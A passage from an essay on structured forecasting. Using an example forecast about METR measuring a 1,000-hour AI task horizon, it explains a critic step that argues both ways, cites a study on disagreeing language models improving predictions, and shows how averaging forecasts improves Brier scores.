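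The critic comes fourth because by then there is something specific to criticise. Here is how the discussion might go:

| Criticism | Change | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The faster futures gained weight without any new evidence | Return to the earlier weights | 20% |
| METR may not have tasks long enough to measure a 1,000-hour horizon | Lower the chance of "yes" in a research speed-up from 90% to 50% | 18% |
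| No future allows for governments halting large training runs | Add one with a weight of 10% and almost no chance of "yes" | 16% |
| The doubling time has fallen before | Raise the chance of "yes" under steady progress from 10% to 15% | 18% |

The second and fourth objections nearly cancel out. A critic who argued only for lower numbers would never have raised the fourth. The critic could look for missing futures by doing two short premortems, first imagining that METR has reported 1,000 hours and then that it hasn't come close.

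The evidence for this step is indirect. In Schwenk's 1982 experiment, people who received both criticism and a counter-plan did no better than people who received only criticism. But the critics in such experiments attacked a plan or a single prediction, not a set of weights.

A newer study shows the risk of criticism that always opposes the forecaster. In *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions*, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions, explained each one to a language model that either supported or challenged their reasoning, and then gave a final prediction. When the first prediction was wrong, talking to the challenging model led to a more accurate final prediction than talking to the supportive one. When the first prediction was already accurate, talking to a model made it worse. Forecasters can't know in advance whether their first prediction is accurate,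 which is another reason to have the critic argue both ways.

The last step is to average the forecaster's estimate with those of other people. If two colleagues who worked on the question separately say 8% and 22%, and the forecaster says 18%, the average is 16%. The colleagues should write down their forecasts before they hear the critic, because otherwise all three may make the same mistake.

For two forecasts a and b, the Brier score of their average is better than the average of their two scores by

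(a − b)² / 2

This is true whether or not the event happens, so averaging always beats picking one of the two at random. For 8% and 22%, the gain is about 0.01. Averaging doesn't always beat the better forecaster, so it makes sense to choose colleagues with good records. In the second year of the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five teams. In the first week of a question, members of these teams averaged a Brier score of 0.25, compared with about 0.39 for members of ordinary teams. Some of that advantage may have come from working with other good forecasters.

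If no colleague is available, the forecaster could average the final 18% with the original 10% to get 14%. Experiments on averaging two guesses from one person offer some support for this. But the forecaster had reasons for each change from 10% to 18%, and averaging halves their effect. Averaging makes more sense when the forecaster can't say why the second number is better than the first.

A team using this sequence should record its forecast after every step, which here would be 10%, 28%, 18% and 16%. After a few dozen questions, it can score each step's forecasts separately and drop any step that has been making them less accurate.
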